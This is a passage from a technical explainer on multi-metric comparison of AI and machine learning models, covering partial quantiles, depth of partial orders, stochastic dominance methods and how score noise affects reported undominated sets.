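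Quantile points are harder to estimate than *τ*. For two independent, evenly spread metrics, the proven convergence rate over a range of levels is *n*^(−1/4), so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for *τ*. The estimated points can also come out in the wrong order. In a simulation with 5,000 profiles, the estimated 35% point was (0.39, 0.44) and the estimated 40% point was (0.47, 0.42), although the true points rise on both metrics. Belloni and Winkler address this by sorting the estimates on each metric separately, which never increases the total error if the true points do rise. The index *τ* doesn't have this problem, because a model's *τ* is never lower than that of a model it dominates.

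### Concentration as metrics are added

The number of incomparable pairs grows quickly with the number of metrics, and this changes what a partial quantile means. Belloni and Winkler give exact results for *d* independent metrics without ties. The quantile point at level *τ* is then at the same ordinary quantile on every metric:

*τ*^(1/*d*) / (*τ*^(1/*d*) + (1 − *τ*)^(1/*d*))

The share of the population comparable with it is

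1 / (*τ*^(1/*d*) + (1 − *τ*)^(1/*d*))^*d*

At the 50% level, the quantile point has the median score on every metric and is comparable with 1/2^(*d*−1) of the population. This is the lowest share at any level, so it is also the overall comparability. Each additional metric halves it, which is the exact form of the paper's "curse of dimensionality".

The second and third columns of this table apply the two formulas at the 90% level.

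| Independent metrics | Percentile on each metric at the 90% point | Share comparable with the 90% point | Random profiles with *τ* below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 75 | 62.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 68 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 61 | 9% | 58% |
| 10 | 55 | 0.3% | 70% |

With ten metrics, a profile only slightly above the median on each one is at the 90% quantile. It is better than 90% of the profiles comparable with it, but only 0.3% of the population is comparable with it.

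The last column shows a related effect, that *τ* itself moves towards 0 or 1. Suppose a profile is at the ordinary quantiles *u*₁ to *u*_*d*. The chance that a random rival is below it on every metric is the product of the *u*'s, and the chance that a rival is above it on every metric is the product of the (1 − *u*)'s. So

*τ* / (1 − *τ*) = *u*₁/(1 − *u*₁) × … × *u*_*d*/(1 − *u*_*d*)

Each new metric multiplies these odds by another random factor, which tends to push them towards zero or infinity. Belloni and Winkler also state that, for any positive *C*, the chance that *τ* is within 0.5 − *C*/√*d* of one half is at most 1/*C*. This bound is too weak to be useful with ten metrics, so the table uses the exact distribution.

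A high surface can serve as a relaxed Pareto front, which admits profiles that lose to a few comparable profiles. Belloni and Winkler call this a partially efficient frontier. But with ten independent metrics, about 35% of random profiles have a *τ* above 0.9, so relaxing the front doesn't make it more selective. Positive correlation between metrics weakens all these effects. If the metrics are perfectly correlated, all profiles are comparable and partial quantiles are ordinary quantiles.

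### Diets and investment funds

Two of Belloni and Winkler's applications show how much the results depend on correlation. The first uses a 1985 US diet survey and treats more iron and more protein as better. People who ate more of one tended to eat more of the other, and every estimated quantile point was comparable with more than 78% of the diets. The 90% point was 15.8 mg of iron and 88 g of protein a day. Taking the 90% quantile of each nutrient separately gives a more extreme diet of 16.3 mg and 95 g.

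The second application rates investment funds on risk-adjusted return and on market timing, which measures how much more a fund moves with a rising market than with a falling one. Funds that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Each quantile point was comparable with fewer than 20% of the funds, and the overall comparability was 0.0065. Small random changes could therefore greatly affect a fund's *τ*.

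Belloni and Winkler suggest that most of the funds may be close to an efficient frontier and make different trade-offs. That is possible, but low comparability is weak evidence for it, because uniformly poor funds with the same trade-off would be just as hard to compare. Both measures also come from one regression, and estimation errors tend to push them in opposite directions, so noise may explain part of the conflict between them. The same caution applies to a pool of AI models in which hardly any model dominates another.

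### Compared with a range of weights

Cone quantiles are suitable only if weighted averages are a sensible way to trade one metric for another, and someone has to choose the range of weights. Partial quantiles require only that the order used to compare models is right. Hamel and Kostner object that relying on the order alone leads to concepts "very far" from quantiles of a single metric. Partial quantile surfaces need not be convex or nested, unlike Hamel and Kostner's sets.

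Belloni and Winkler give an example with two equally large groups of specialists. One group scores between −1 and 1 on the first metric and between 1 and 3 on the second, and the other has these ranges swapped. The partial median consists of two profiles, (0, 2) and (2, 0), one at the centre of each group. Under Hamel and Kostner's definition, with all weights allowed, the median set is instead every profile with at least 1 on both metrics. The corner of this set is the compromise (1, 1), which is not comparable with any member of either group.

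The partial median describes this population better, because it shows two kinds of model and no typical one. The cone median is more useful as a standard, because a developer can use it to see what scores a model would need to be at least average under any weights.

Cone ranks favour all-rounders, whereas a model does well on *τ* when few comparable models are better than it, which a specialist can achieve by being best at one thing. A and D have the same cone rank but different values of *τ*, because no comparable model is better than A and one is better than D. Like cone ranks, partial quantiles don't depend on the size of the gaps between models.

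Partial quantiles work with any partial order, so an evaluator can use them with one that comes from a range of weights. If capability must have between 40% and 60% of the weight, only A and C remain incomparable.

| Model | *p* and *τ*, any weights | *p* and *τ*, capability weight 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| C | 0.4 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.75 |
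| D | 0.6 and 2/3 | 1 and 0.4 |
| E | 1 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.2 |

Narrowing the range of weights never lowers *p*, but it can lower *τ*. Here, A and C lose their perfect *τ* because they are now comparable with B, which beats them. The narrower range makes *τ* much more informative in this example, but it requires a judgment about weights.

### Typical and outlying orders

Partial quantiles place one profile within a single population. Evaluators often have many data sets instead, each giving its own partial order of the same models. Blocher, Schollmeyer, Nalenz and Jansen (2024), in *Comparing machine learning algorithms by union-free generic depth*, treat each order as one observation and measure how typical it is. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* uses the same measure.

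The idea comes from simplicial depth, which measures how central a point on a graph is by the share of triangles drawn between data points that enclose it. For orders, a group of orders replaces the triangle. The group encloses an order if that order includes every pairwise ranking shared by all members of the group, and only rankings that appear in at least one member.

Suppose that three data sets order models A, B and D, and that any pair not mentioned is incomparable:

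- Data set 1 puts B above D.
- Data set 2 puts B above both D and A.
- Data set 3 puts both B and D above A.

The orders from data sets 2 and 3 share only "B above A", but between them they also include "B above D" and "D above A", so they enclose the complete ranking B, D, A. The orders from data sets 1 and 3 share nothing, so they enclose every partial order that can be built from those three pairwise rankings.

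The measure uses only groups that enclose something besides their own members and that smaller groups can't replace. The terms "generic" and "union-free" refer to these two conditions. The conditions exclude the group of orders 1 and 2, which encloses nothing else, and the group of all three, which encloses the same orders as the group of 1 and 3. An order's depth is the share of the remaining groups that enclose it, with more weight given to groups of common orders.

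Two groups remain here. Both enclose the orders from data sets 2 and 3, so those orders have depth 1. Only one encloses the order from data set 1, so that order has depth 0.5. The ranking B, D, A also has depth 1, although no data set produced it. Any order that puts A above B has depth 0, because no data set did so. *Union-Free Generic Depth for Non-Standard Data* (2024) extends the definition to other kinds of data and calls the deepest object the "ufg-median".

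Blocher, Schollmeyer and colleagues compared five standard classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML. They ranked one classifier above another only if it did at least as well on accuracy and three other performance measures. The 80 data sets produced 58 different orders. The deepest, or most central, order was a complete ranking: random forests, decision trees, nearest neighbours, lasso and logistic regression. It was also the most common, but its depth was only 0.34, so even this order was not very central.

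The top of that ranking was more stable than the rest. Random forests beat all four other classifiers in each of the 35 deepest orders, while decision trees beat nearest neighbours only in the deepest 13. In the least typical order, with a depth of 0.05, random forests lost to every other classifier. A data set with such an unusual order is worth checking, because it may contain errors or be a kind of problem on which the usually best classifier fails. All the classifiers ran with default settings, so the results may not hold for tuned versions.

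Calculating the depth of an order requires the whole collection of orders, not just pairwise win counts. Gordienko and colleagues use a different depth to produce one ranking for a whole benchmark. They look for a ranking that respects every pairwise result on which at least *k* data sets agree, with *k* as small as possible. This depth uses less information, and it requires a complete ranking from each data set, so it can't return "incomparable".

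*Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) applied union-free generic depth to language models. The researchers studied decoding methods, the procedures that turn a model's word probabilities into text, and scored each text on coherence, diversity and how predictable it was to the model. They ranked all 354 combinations of model and decoding settings using a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. They then took four of the highest-ranked combinations, all of which used the same Mistral model with different settings, and calculated the depth of their orders over 1,314 prompts. The deepest order, with a depth of 0.977, ranked none of the four above any other.

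The analysis covered only four methods because the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of observations. Four methods have at most 219 different partial orders, which limits the computing time, but five can have 4,231.

The high depth shows that the three measures rarely agreed on an individual prompt. This is partly because all three had to agree, and Garces Arias and colleagues also treated exact ties as incomparable. The result does not mean that the four methods are equally good overall, or that their average scores are incomparable. One method could have the best average on all three measures even if, on most prompts, it scored worse than another method on at least one of them.

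## Dominance between whole distributions of results

Averaging a model's results over the test items hides how bad its worst answers are and whether its failures on different metrics occur on the same prompts. Both matter for safety. Stochastic dominance preserves this information because it compares models by the full distribution of their results, meaning how often each model produced each score profile.

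### What averages hide

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. If a model gives one dangerous answer per million queries, it will give about a thousand in a billion queries. A test of 5,000 prompts would produce no such answer 99.5% of the time, and no method of comparing test results can detect a failure that isn't in them. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, where harmful answers are common, and correcting for how much less likely the original model is to give them.

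Averaging hides other failures that do appear in the test. *SHARP* (2026) adds up a model's risks from several kinds of harm on each prompt, so a prompt on which the model fails in several ways gets a high total. Its main safety comparison averages these totals over only the worst 5% of prompts.

Models G and H from the discussion of value at risk show why it matters which prompts a model fails on. On each metric, both models score zero on 10% of prompts and 80 on the rest, so their averages are identical. But H fails both metrics on the same prompts, while G fails them on different prompts, so H gives an answer that is both helpful and safe 90% of the time, compared with 80% for G.

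### First-order and second-order dominance

With one metric, a model first-order dominates another if, for every possible score, its share of answers at or below that score is no larger than the other model's. This is equivalent to each of its quantiles being at least as high. It is also equivalent to its average utility being at least as high under every utility function that assigns higher scores at least as much value as lower ones.

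One model second-order dominates another if, for every share *p*, the average score over its worst *p* of answers is at least as high as the other model's. Equivalently, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never falls and in which each extra point adds no more than the one before. People with such utilities are risk-averse, since they lose more from a very bad answer than they gain from an equally large improvement at the top.

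A safety average of 80 can mean 80 on every item, or 100 on four-fifths of items and zero on the rest. Neither the steady model nor the uneven one first-order dominates the other, because the uneven model's scores are lower at the low quantiles and higher at the high ones. The steady model does second-order dominate the uneven one, since its worst fifth of answers averages 80 and the uneven model's averages zero.

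This advantage disappears if the second model's failure rate falls even slightly, from 20% of items to 19%. Its average then rises to 81, above the first model's, and second-order dominance requires the dominant model's average to be at least as high as the other's. A model can therefore never dominate one with a higher average, however severe the other model's failures are.

### Several metrics at once

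With several metrics, one model dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that never falls when any metric rises. There are too many such functions to check one by one, but pairing the models' answers gives an equivalent condition. If both models answered the same number of items, the first dominates exactly when there is a one-to-one pairing of their answers in which the first model's answer is always at least as good on every metric. Paired answers don't have to respond to the same prompt. The general version of such a pairing is called a coupling.

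G and H each give ten answers. H has nine good answers and one double failure, while G has eight good answers and two single failures. G does not dominate H, because each of H's nine good answers would have to be paired with a good answer from G, and G has only eight. H does not dominate G either, because its double failure would have to be paired with an answer from G that is no better, and G has none. The two models are therefore incomparable. First-order dominance can never rank two models with equal averages unless their distributions are identical, because a lead in any pair would make at least one of the dominating model's averages higher.

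A weaker definition requires only that, for any list of cutoffs, one per metric, the dominating model's share of answers at or below all of them is no larger than the other model's. The two definitions are equivalent for one metric but not for two or more, as *Center-Outward q-Dominance* (van der Laag, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a two-point counterexample of the same kind as G and H. G dominates H under the weaker definition because G never fails on both metrics at once. But G also gives fewer answers that are both helpful and safe, so the weaker definition would mislead an evaluator who needs both.

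### Which differences count

First-order dominance uses only the order of the scores, which wastes information when the size of a difference is meaningful, as it is for accuracy. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that uses the sizes of differences where they are meaningful and ignores them elsewhere. The evaluator first classifies each metric as cardinal if its differences can be compared, or ordinal if only the order of its values matters, as with ratings from 1 to 5.

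A utility function is then admissible if it follows two rules:

- A profile that is at least as good as another on every metric has at least as much utility.
- One improvement is worth at least as much as another if it gains at least as much on every cardinal metric and, on every ordinal metric, starts no higher and ends no lower.

For example, suppose accuracy is cardinal and speed is ordinal. Going from 0.70 accuracy and slow speed to 0.80 and fast must be worth at least as much as going from 0.60 and medium to 0.65 and fast. Admissible functions can value a step from slow to medium more or less than a step from medium to fast, because the rules don't determine which step is larger.

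Under generalized stochastic dominance (GSD), one model dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every admissible utility function. The GSD-front contains the models that no other model strictly dominates.

If every metric is ordinal, GSD is ordinary first-order dominance. If every metric is cardinal and any score is possible, the second rule gives equal gains equal value wherever they occur, so utility is a weighted sum and GSD compares only averages. Treating a safety score as cardinal therefore removes most of the protection the method should provide, because when the ordinal metrics are held fixed, a fall from 20 to zero lowers utility no more than a fall from 100 to 80. An evaluator worried about rare severe failures should treat the severity of harm as ordinal.

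To check dominance, a computer searches for the admissible function that is worst for the supposed winner. If the supposed winner's average utility is still at least as high as its competitor's under that function, it dominates. The search is a linear program because the unknowns are the utilities of the profiles that occurred in the test, and the two rules are linear constraints on them. The second rule compares pairs of profiles with other pairs, so the number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of profiles. Storing the constraints and repeatedly solving the program use the most memory and time.

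### Three classifiers on four data sets

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the GSD-front with three invented classifiers. Each cell gives a classifier's accuracy and training speed on one data set.

| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

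Here, a classifier drops out of the Pareto front only if a single rival beats it on each of the four data sets. C2 beats C1 on all four, so C1 drops out. C3 beats C2 on the first two data sets and loses to it on the last two, so the Pareto front is C2 and C3.

GSD ignores which data set a result came from. If all four data sets are equally likely, C3's results can be paired with C2's in reverse order:

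- C3 on data set 4 equals C2 on data set 1.
- C3 on data set 3 equals C2 on data set 2.
- C3 on data set 2 equals C2 on data set 3.
- C3 on data set 1 beats C2 on data set 4, with 0.99 against 0.96.

C3 is better than C2 in one pair and never worse, so it dominates C2, and the GSD-front contains only C3. Whether to ignore which data set each result came from depends on the user. Someone who doesn't know which kind of problem will come next should prefer C3, but someone whose problems resemble data set 4 should not.

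Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front is never larger than this Pareto front. If one model is better than another on every data set, it has a higher average utility under every admissible function, so it also dominates the other by GSD.

The theorem doesn't apply to the more familiar undominated set, which compares average scores. For that set the relation is reversed, and the GSD-front contains every classifier that is undominated on averages, and possibly others. This is because weighted averages with positive weights are admissible utility functions, so a classifier that strictly GSD-dominates another also has averages at least as high on every metric and higher on at least one.

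### From a sample to a front

The benchmark's data sets are only a sample of the problems a classifier might face, so the front computed from them is an estimate. Jansen and colleagues prove that it converges to the true front as data sets are added, under four conditions:

- The data sets are independent draws from one population.
- No two classifiers are equivalent under GSD.
- The sets of profiles above a utility cutoff are not too varied, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension. This holds if one metric is continuous and the others have finitely many grades.
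- The calculation forgives a small shortfall in utility when deciding whether a rival dominates, and this tolerance shrinks to zero no faster than *s*^(−1/4), where *s* is the number of data sets.

Without the third condition, the estimate ends up containing the whole true front but may also contain other classifiers. The fourth condition is demanding in practice, because with 80 data sets *s*^(−1/4) is about a third, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The published fronts use a tolerance of zero, which guarantees that the estimated front isn't empty.

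A separate test checks whether a particular classifier belongs to the true front. For each rival, the null hypothesis is that the rival dominates this classifier.

1. Find the rival's smallest lead in average utility under any admissible function. If the rival dominates in the sample, this isn't negative.
2. Pool the two classifiers' profiles, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate the same number. Repeat this many times.
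3. Reject the hypothesis if the original number is among the lowest 5%.
4. Place the candidate in the front only if the test rejects dominance by every rival.

A stricter variant divides the 5% by the number of rivals. It can then be used to identify a group of rivals that do not dominate the candidate, even if some others might. Either way, success shows only that, for each rival, there is some admissible way of valuing the results under which the candidate does better.

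The robust version assumes that up to *k* of the *s* data sets came from an unknown source and takes the worst case. A random split then counts towards rejection only if its number exceeds the original one by more than 2*k*/(*s* − *k*). With *s* = 80 and *k* = 7, this threshold is 0.19.

### Results on OpenML and PMLB

Jansen and colleagues treated accuracy as cardinal in their comparison of seven classifiers on 80 OpenML data sets. Training and test times depend on the computer, so they sorted these into ten grades and treated them as ordinal. The second experiment compared a new classifier called CRE with five established ones on 62 data sets from PMLB, another public collection. Its metrics were accuracy, accuracy after random changes to 20% of the inputs, and accuracy after random changes to 20% of the labels. The last two were treated as ordinal.

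The last row of the table follows from the average scores they published.

| | OpenML | PMLB |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 7 | 6 |
| Pareto front, data set by data set | All 7 | All 6 |
| GSD-front | Random forest, decision tree, nearest neighbours | All except CRE |
| Undominated on average scores | Random forest, decision tree, nearest neighbours | Random forest |

On OpenML, the GSD-front is much smaller than the data-set-by-data-set front, but it contains the same three classifiers that simple averages give. Comparing distributions made a difference on PMLB, where the random forest had the highest average on all three metrics but dominated only CRE. Each of the other four classifiers does better than the random forest under some admissible utility function, which a table of averages doesn't show.

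The decision tree's success on OpenML is surprising, since it dominated the usually stronger support vector machine and XGBoost. Jansen and colleagues checked the result against the support vector machine. The tree was better on all three metrics for 27 data sets, and better on at least one and worse on none for nine more. On 41, the support vector machine was more accurate but slower in training or testing, and it did not beat the tree outright on any data set. But OpenML's users choose their own settings for the runs they upload, so these may not be the best results each classifier can achieve.

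The test then checked whether the support vector machine belongs to the front. It rejected dominance by nearest neighbours, XGBoost, random forest and the elastic net (a form of regularised regression), but not by the decision tree or logistic regression. The four rejections would still hold if about seven of the 80 data sets came from an arbitrary source. For CRE, the test did not reject dominance by any of the five rivals. There is therefore no evidence that CRE adds anything to the established classifiers, though failing to reject dominance doesn't prove that CRE is dominated.

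First-order dominance was much less informative on the OpenML data. A standard test at the 5% level found no significant differences because it couldn't use the size of the accuracy gaps. Separate tests on each metric ruled out none of the seven classifiers. *PerfArena* also relies on separate tests, which would treat G and H as equals because they don't account for which failures coincide.

### Human and machine text

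In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the GSD test to language model output. They had Qwen 2.5-7B continue 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews collections with each of five decoding methods. Each prompt also had a human continuation. Of the five methods, beam search and contrastive search are deterministic, while temperature, top-*k* and nucleus sampling choose words partly at random.

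Each of the 300 texts received three scores. Two researchers each gave it an ordinal rating from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The third score, Q\*Text, is cardinal and combines coherence, diversity and predictability.

For each of the five decoding methods, the test rejected at the 5% level the hypothesis that the method dominated the human text. The human text can therefore be called undominated, which is a weaker claim than saying it was better. The researchers tested only the human text, so one or more of the decoding methods may also have been undominated.

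The result is also fragile because it depends on all five comparisons being significant, and four of them stop being significant if more than one of the 50 prompts comes from an arbitrary source. This matters because the prompts came from two collections, and the raters, who were also authors, may have changed their standards as they read.

Garces Arias and colleagues present GSD as a way to avoid arbitrary weights. It leaves the trade-off between Q\*Text and the ratings open, but Q\*Text is itself a harmonic mean of three penalised measures, so the trade-offs among those three were already fixed.

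### Measuring how far dominance fails

Strict dominance between distributions is rare, because a single bad answer can rule it out. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, measure how close one model comes to dominating another. They start from the pairing condition. If no pairing gives the first model a win or tie on every metric in every pair, they look for the pairing with the smallest total shortfall. Optimal transport is the problem of matching two distributions so that a total like this is as small as possible.

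The violation ratio is the smallest shortfall divided by the smallest total of shortfalls and leads. In the simplest version, it is 0 if the first model dominates and 1 if the second does. The first model "almost dominates" if the ratio is below a chosen threshold.

For ten answers each from G and H, the best pairing matches eight good answers from G with eight good answers from H. It pairs G's unsafe but helpful answer with H's double failure, where G leads by 80 points, and G's other failure with H's ninth good answer, where G trails by 80. With squared differences, the shortfall is 6,400 out of a total of 12,800, so the ratio is 0.5 in both directions and the measure favors neither model.

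Exact optimal transport has two drawbacks. It is a linear program with *n*² unknowns for *n* answers per model, and its estimation error can shrink as slowly as *n*^(−1/*d*) for *d* metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error could take 512 times as much data. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty that spreads each answer over several partners. The fast Sinkhorn algorithm then solves the problem in about *n*² steps, and the error shrinks as *n*^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. They also prove that resampling the data gives valid confidence intervals for the ratio.

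Their main experiment compared 12 language models on up to 5,000 instructions, using nine automatic measures of text quality, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer with a reference answer. They used a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments as the standard. Their method's ranking was closer to this standard than the rankings from two methods that first combine the nine measures into one number. One of those two methods ignores dependence between the measures, and the other accounts for it but needs much more data.

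This is encouraging, though it shows agreement with another language model and not with people. The cost function also weakens the link to dominance. For mathematical reasons, Rioux and colleagues replaced the shortfall with a smooth curve, log(1 + e^(*βz*)), where *z* is the shortfall on one metric. The curve resembles a true shortfall only when *β* is large, and they set it to 0.2. On metrics that run from 0 to 1, the curve is then almost a straight line. A straight-line cost function depends only on the averages, so the method would come close to ranking models by the sum of their average scores.

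### Matching every model to one grid

Matching 12 models in pairs takes 132 calculations, one for each ordered pair. The matches may also be inconsistent, since an answer from the first model can be matched with one answer from the second and one from the third that are not matched with each other. The q-dominance method of van der Laag and colleagues avoids both problems by matching each model once to a common grid.

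With two metrics, the grid consists of points on concentric circles. For 64 answers, it could have eight circles with eight points each. The method assigns each model's answers to the grid points so that the total squared distance between answers and points is as small as possible. Typical answers end up near the centre and extreme ones on the outer circles, in a direction that reflects how they are extreme. One model q-dominates another if its answer is at least as good as the other's on every metric at every grid point within a distance *q* of the centre, where the outermost circle has a radius of 1.

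If one model q-dominates another at *q* = 0.9, their results can be paired so that the first model is at least as good in at least 90% of pairs. A smaller *q* relaxes this requirement. A model that q-dominates another for every *q* below 1 also dominates it in the strong sense. One calculation gives the result for every *q*.

This relaxation is a problem for safety because the outer tenth of the distribution, which it ignores, contains the most extreme answers, including the worst failures. Van der Laag and colleagues give a bound under which the supposedly better model's average utility can still be lower by up to 1 − *q* times the full range of utility. At *q* = 0.9, that model could give a catastrophic answer on almost one item in ten.

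Their first experiment contains a mild case of this. They re-ranked seven methods for tuning machine learning systems on 25 problems. Such methods are usually scored by average hypervolume, the measure of coverage described earlier for undominated sets. Under q-dominance, six of the seven methods were close together, and only one failed to improve significantly on random search, compared with three under hypervolume. The two rankings also put different methods first. On one problem where these two methods had nearly equal hypervolume, the one that usually did better but had a slightly higher risk of bad results came out clearly ahead under q-dominance.

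The second experiment used q-dominance in an evolutionary algorithm that searches for good trade-offs when its measurements are noisy. On four of five test problems, this algorithm improved faster than versions that used averages or single measurements. Neither experiment involved language models.

Matching each model once may be slower than the pairwise method when there are thousands of items, because each assignment takes about *n*³ steps, while each round of the Sinkhorn algorithm takes about *n*². The theory also assumes smoothly varying scores, which pass-or-fail safety tests don't produce. The method has no settings to tune, but rescaling one metric can change the assignment and hence the result.

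### How a ranking comes back

Relaxing dominance ranks more pairs, and the obvious objection is that this brings back the trade-offs that dominance was meant to avoid, in a form that few readers will notice. Suppose model J scores 80 on every safety item, while K scores 100 on 99% of items and zero on 1%. Neither dominates the other. The violation ratio for K over J, with squared differences, is

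(0.01 × 80²) / (0.01 × 80² + 0.99 × 20²) = 64 / 460 = 0.14

K almost dominates J at a threshold of 0.25, but the pair stays unranked at 0.08. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* used both thresholds, as well as 0.4.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport* (2024) lists several alternatives, including restricted dominance, which compares scores only up to a cutoff. For any cutoff below 80, restricted dominance puts J first, because J has no scores that low. Comparing only the averages, 99 for K and 80 for J, puts K first. Choosing a measure or a threshold therefore implicitly decides whether total failure on 1% of items is acceptable, which is a judgment about safety.

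Combining the metrics before testing for dominance also hides a judgment, because the choice of how to combine them can reverse which model dominates. If we average helpfulness and safety for each answer, G second-order dominates H, because only H has answers that score zero. If we give each answer the lower of its two scores, H first-order dominates G, because H has fewer failures.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking* is an early example of combining metrics before testing for dominance. It replaced each score with its percentile among all the models' answers, took a weighted geometric mean across metrics, and tested the results for first- and second-order dominance. Among the 12 models it compared, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate against the other models but close to last by the dominance tests, because its worst answers were very poor. In a second comparison, of toxic language in five models,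 MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most. Falcon 40B ranked fourth when only its own text counted and second when the prompt counted too. These models are now obsolete, but the case for looking at the worst answers still holds.

The study also found it hard to choose one threshold that would rank many models consistently, so it averaged each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranked the models by that average. Rioux and colleagues use the same method, then turn the results of their pairwise tests into a single ranking with a points system. Ranking this way removes the threshold, but it makes a model's position depend on which other models are in the comparison, and it puts even incomparable pairs in order.

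The objection applies less to GSD, which leaves pairs unranked when admissible utility functions order them differently. Its rankings still depend on which metrics the evaluator treats as cardinal. The 2023 version has an optional parameter that excludes utility functions giving very little value to some improvements. Raising it lets GSD rank more pairs, but Jansen and colleagues left it at zero in their tests of the front. They recommend the method for checking whether a new classifier could improve on existing ones, not for finding the best one.

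Evaluators who relax dominance can show the judgment involved by publishing the threshold at which each conclusion changes. For J and K, that threshold is 0.14. Readers who know that it comes from total failures on 1% of items can decide whether to accept a higher one.

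## Whether a set avoids false precision

Publishing the threshold at which a conclusion changes makes one judgment visible, but the scores behind the conclusion can still mislead. Comparisons of AI models become falsely precise in three main ways. Undeclared weights can determine how two incomparable models are ranked. So can noise, because a different sample of questions, or a second run on the same questions, would give different scores. A metric may also not measure what it is named for. Reporting a set removes the first problem. It addresses the second only if the evaluator accounts for error in the scores when constructing the set, and it doesn't address the third.

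### What the set removes

When a composite score ranks two incomparable models, the order depends on the score's weights. If nobody has declared and defended those weights, the ranking is more precise than its basis justifies. A set-valued summary ranks two models only when every admissible weight vector gives the same order, so its rankings never depend on an undeclared trade-off between metrics.

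This argument covers only the weights between metrics, but most metrics are also weighted averages. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. A plain average gives more weight to repositories with more tasks. When Huang weighted every repository equally, the gap between two models changed by at least 1 point in 38 of the 45 pairs among the top ten, and by at least 5 points in seven pairs. An undominated set that used the plain average as its coding metric would still depend on that choice of weights.

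Computing the set does not remove noise from the scores, because dominance depends only on which score is higher. A lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points, and if the lead is due to chance, the set is wrong. It also does not correct badly named metrics, because the calculation uses only the numbers. Changing a column heading from "safety" to "politeness" would not change which models are in the set.

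### A lead of ten points and a lead of one

B dominates D, scoring 80 against 70 on both capability and safety. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is about right for a test of 500 pass-or-fail questions, and all the errors are independent and roughly normal. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. If B's true lead is 10 points on each metric, B scores higher on a given metric 99.98% of the time and on both metrics 99.96% of the time (99.98% squared). With a true lead of 1 point, these figures fall to 64% and 41%.

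| B's true lead on both metrics | B appears to dominate D | They appear incomparable | D appears to dominate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99.96% | 0.04% | Almost never |
| 5 points | 92% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 41% | 46% | 13% |

If B's true lead is 1 point on every metric, the models will most likely look incomparable, even though B is better on all of them. Adding metrics makes this error more common. If B were truly 5 points better on each of ten metrics, it would appear to dominate D only about two times in three. With a 1-point lead, it would do so about one time in 90. To detect a 1-point lead as reliably as a 10-point lead, the evaluator would need 100 times as many questions. Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because part of the error then cancels.

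To report an undominated set is to make many such claims at once. In the five-model example, reporting A, B and C as the front implies that some model beats D on both metrics, that some model beats E on both, and that A, B and C each beat any given other model on at least one metric. If the set comes from point estimates alone, reporting it is a sharp claim about which models belong in it, although it looks modest because it names no winner.

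Simultaneous confidence means the statements in a report are all correct at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. Separate 95% intervals don't achieve this. Five models on two metrics have 20 differences between them, and if 20 intervals were independent, all of them would be correct only 36% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate equally among the comparisons. This table gives the lead a model then needs, using the same standard error of 2.8 points.

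| What the evaluator wants to establish | Comparisons | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| The order of one pair on one metric | 1 | 5.5 points |
| One model's rank among 20 on one metric | 19 | 8.5 points |
| Every pair among five models on two metrics | 20 | 8.6 points |
| Every pair among 20 models on one metric | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Every pair among 20 models on ten metrics | 1,900 | 11.9 points |

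Covering 1,900 comparisons instead of one only about doubles the required lead. The small gaps between leading models, often a point or two, are the main difficulty.

An evaluator can account for error in the scores by reporting two lists, one of models confirmed as undominated and one of models the data can't rule out as undominated. The difference between the lists shows how much of the front depends on noise. In the example, every gap is at least 10 points, so both lists contain A, B and C. If every gap were a tenth as large, the first list would be empty and the second would contain all five models.

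*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of ways to shorten a model's written reasoning, measured how often a front survives resampling. For each benchmark, it plotted the score against the length of the reasoning, then redrew the test examples 10,000 times and recomputed the front. The same set reappeared in 95.3% of draws on FaithEval, but in only 30.8% on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Even so, two members of the HarmBench set reappeared in 91.2% and 99.8% of draws. Some models' places on the front can therefore be stable even when the exact set is not, so an evaluator should publish how often each model appears on the front beside the front itself. Methods that search for fronts often skip this problem. *Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (2025) acknowledges that noise makes it unclear which points are truly undominated, but all its experiments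 are free of noise.

### Evidence from leaderboards

The model with the highest measured score is usually one that had some luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues, whose rank intervals for SWE-bench Verified appeared earlier, also estimated its size:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and rank all the models on them.
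2. Record how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds the same model's score on the full test.
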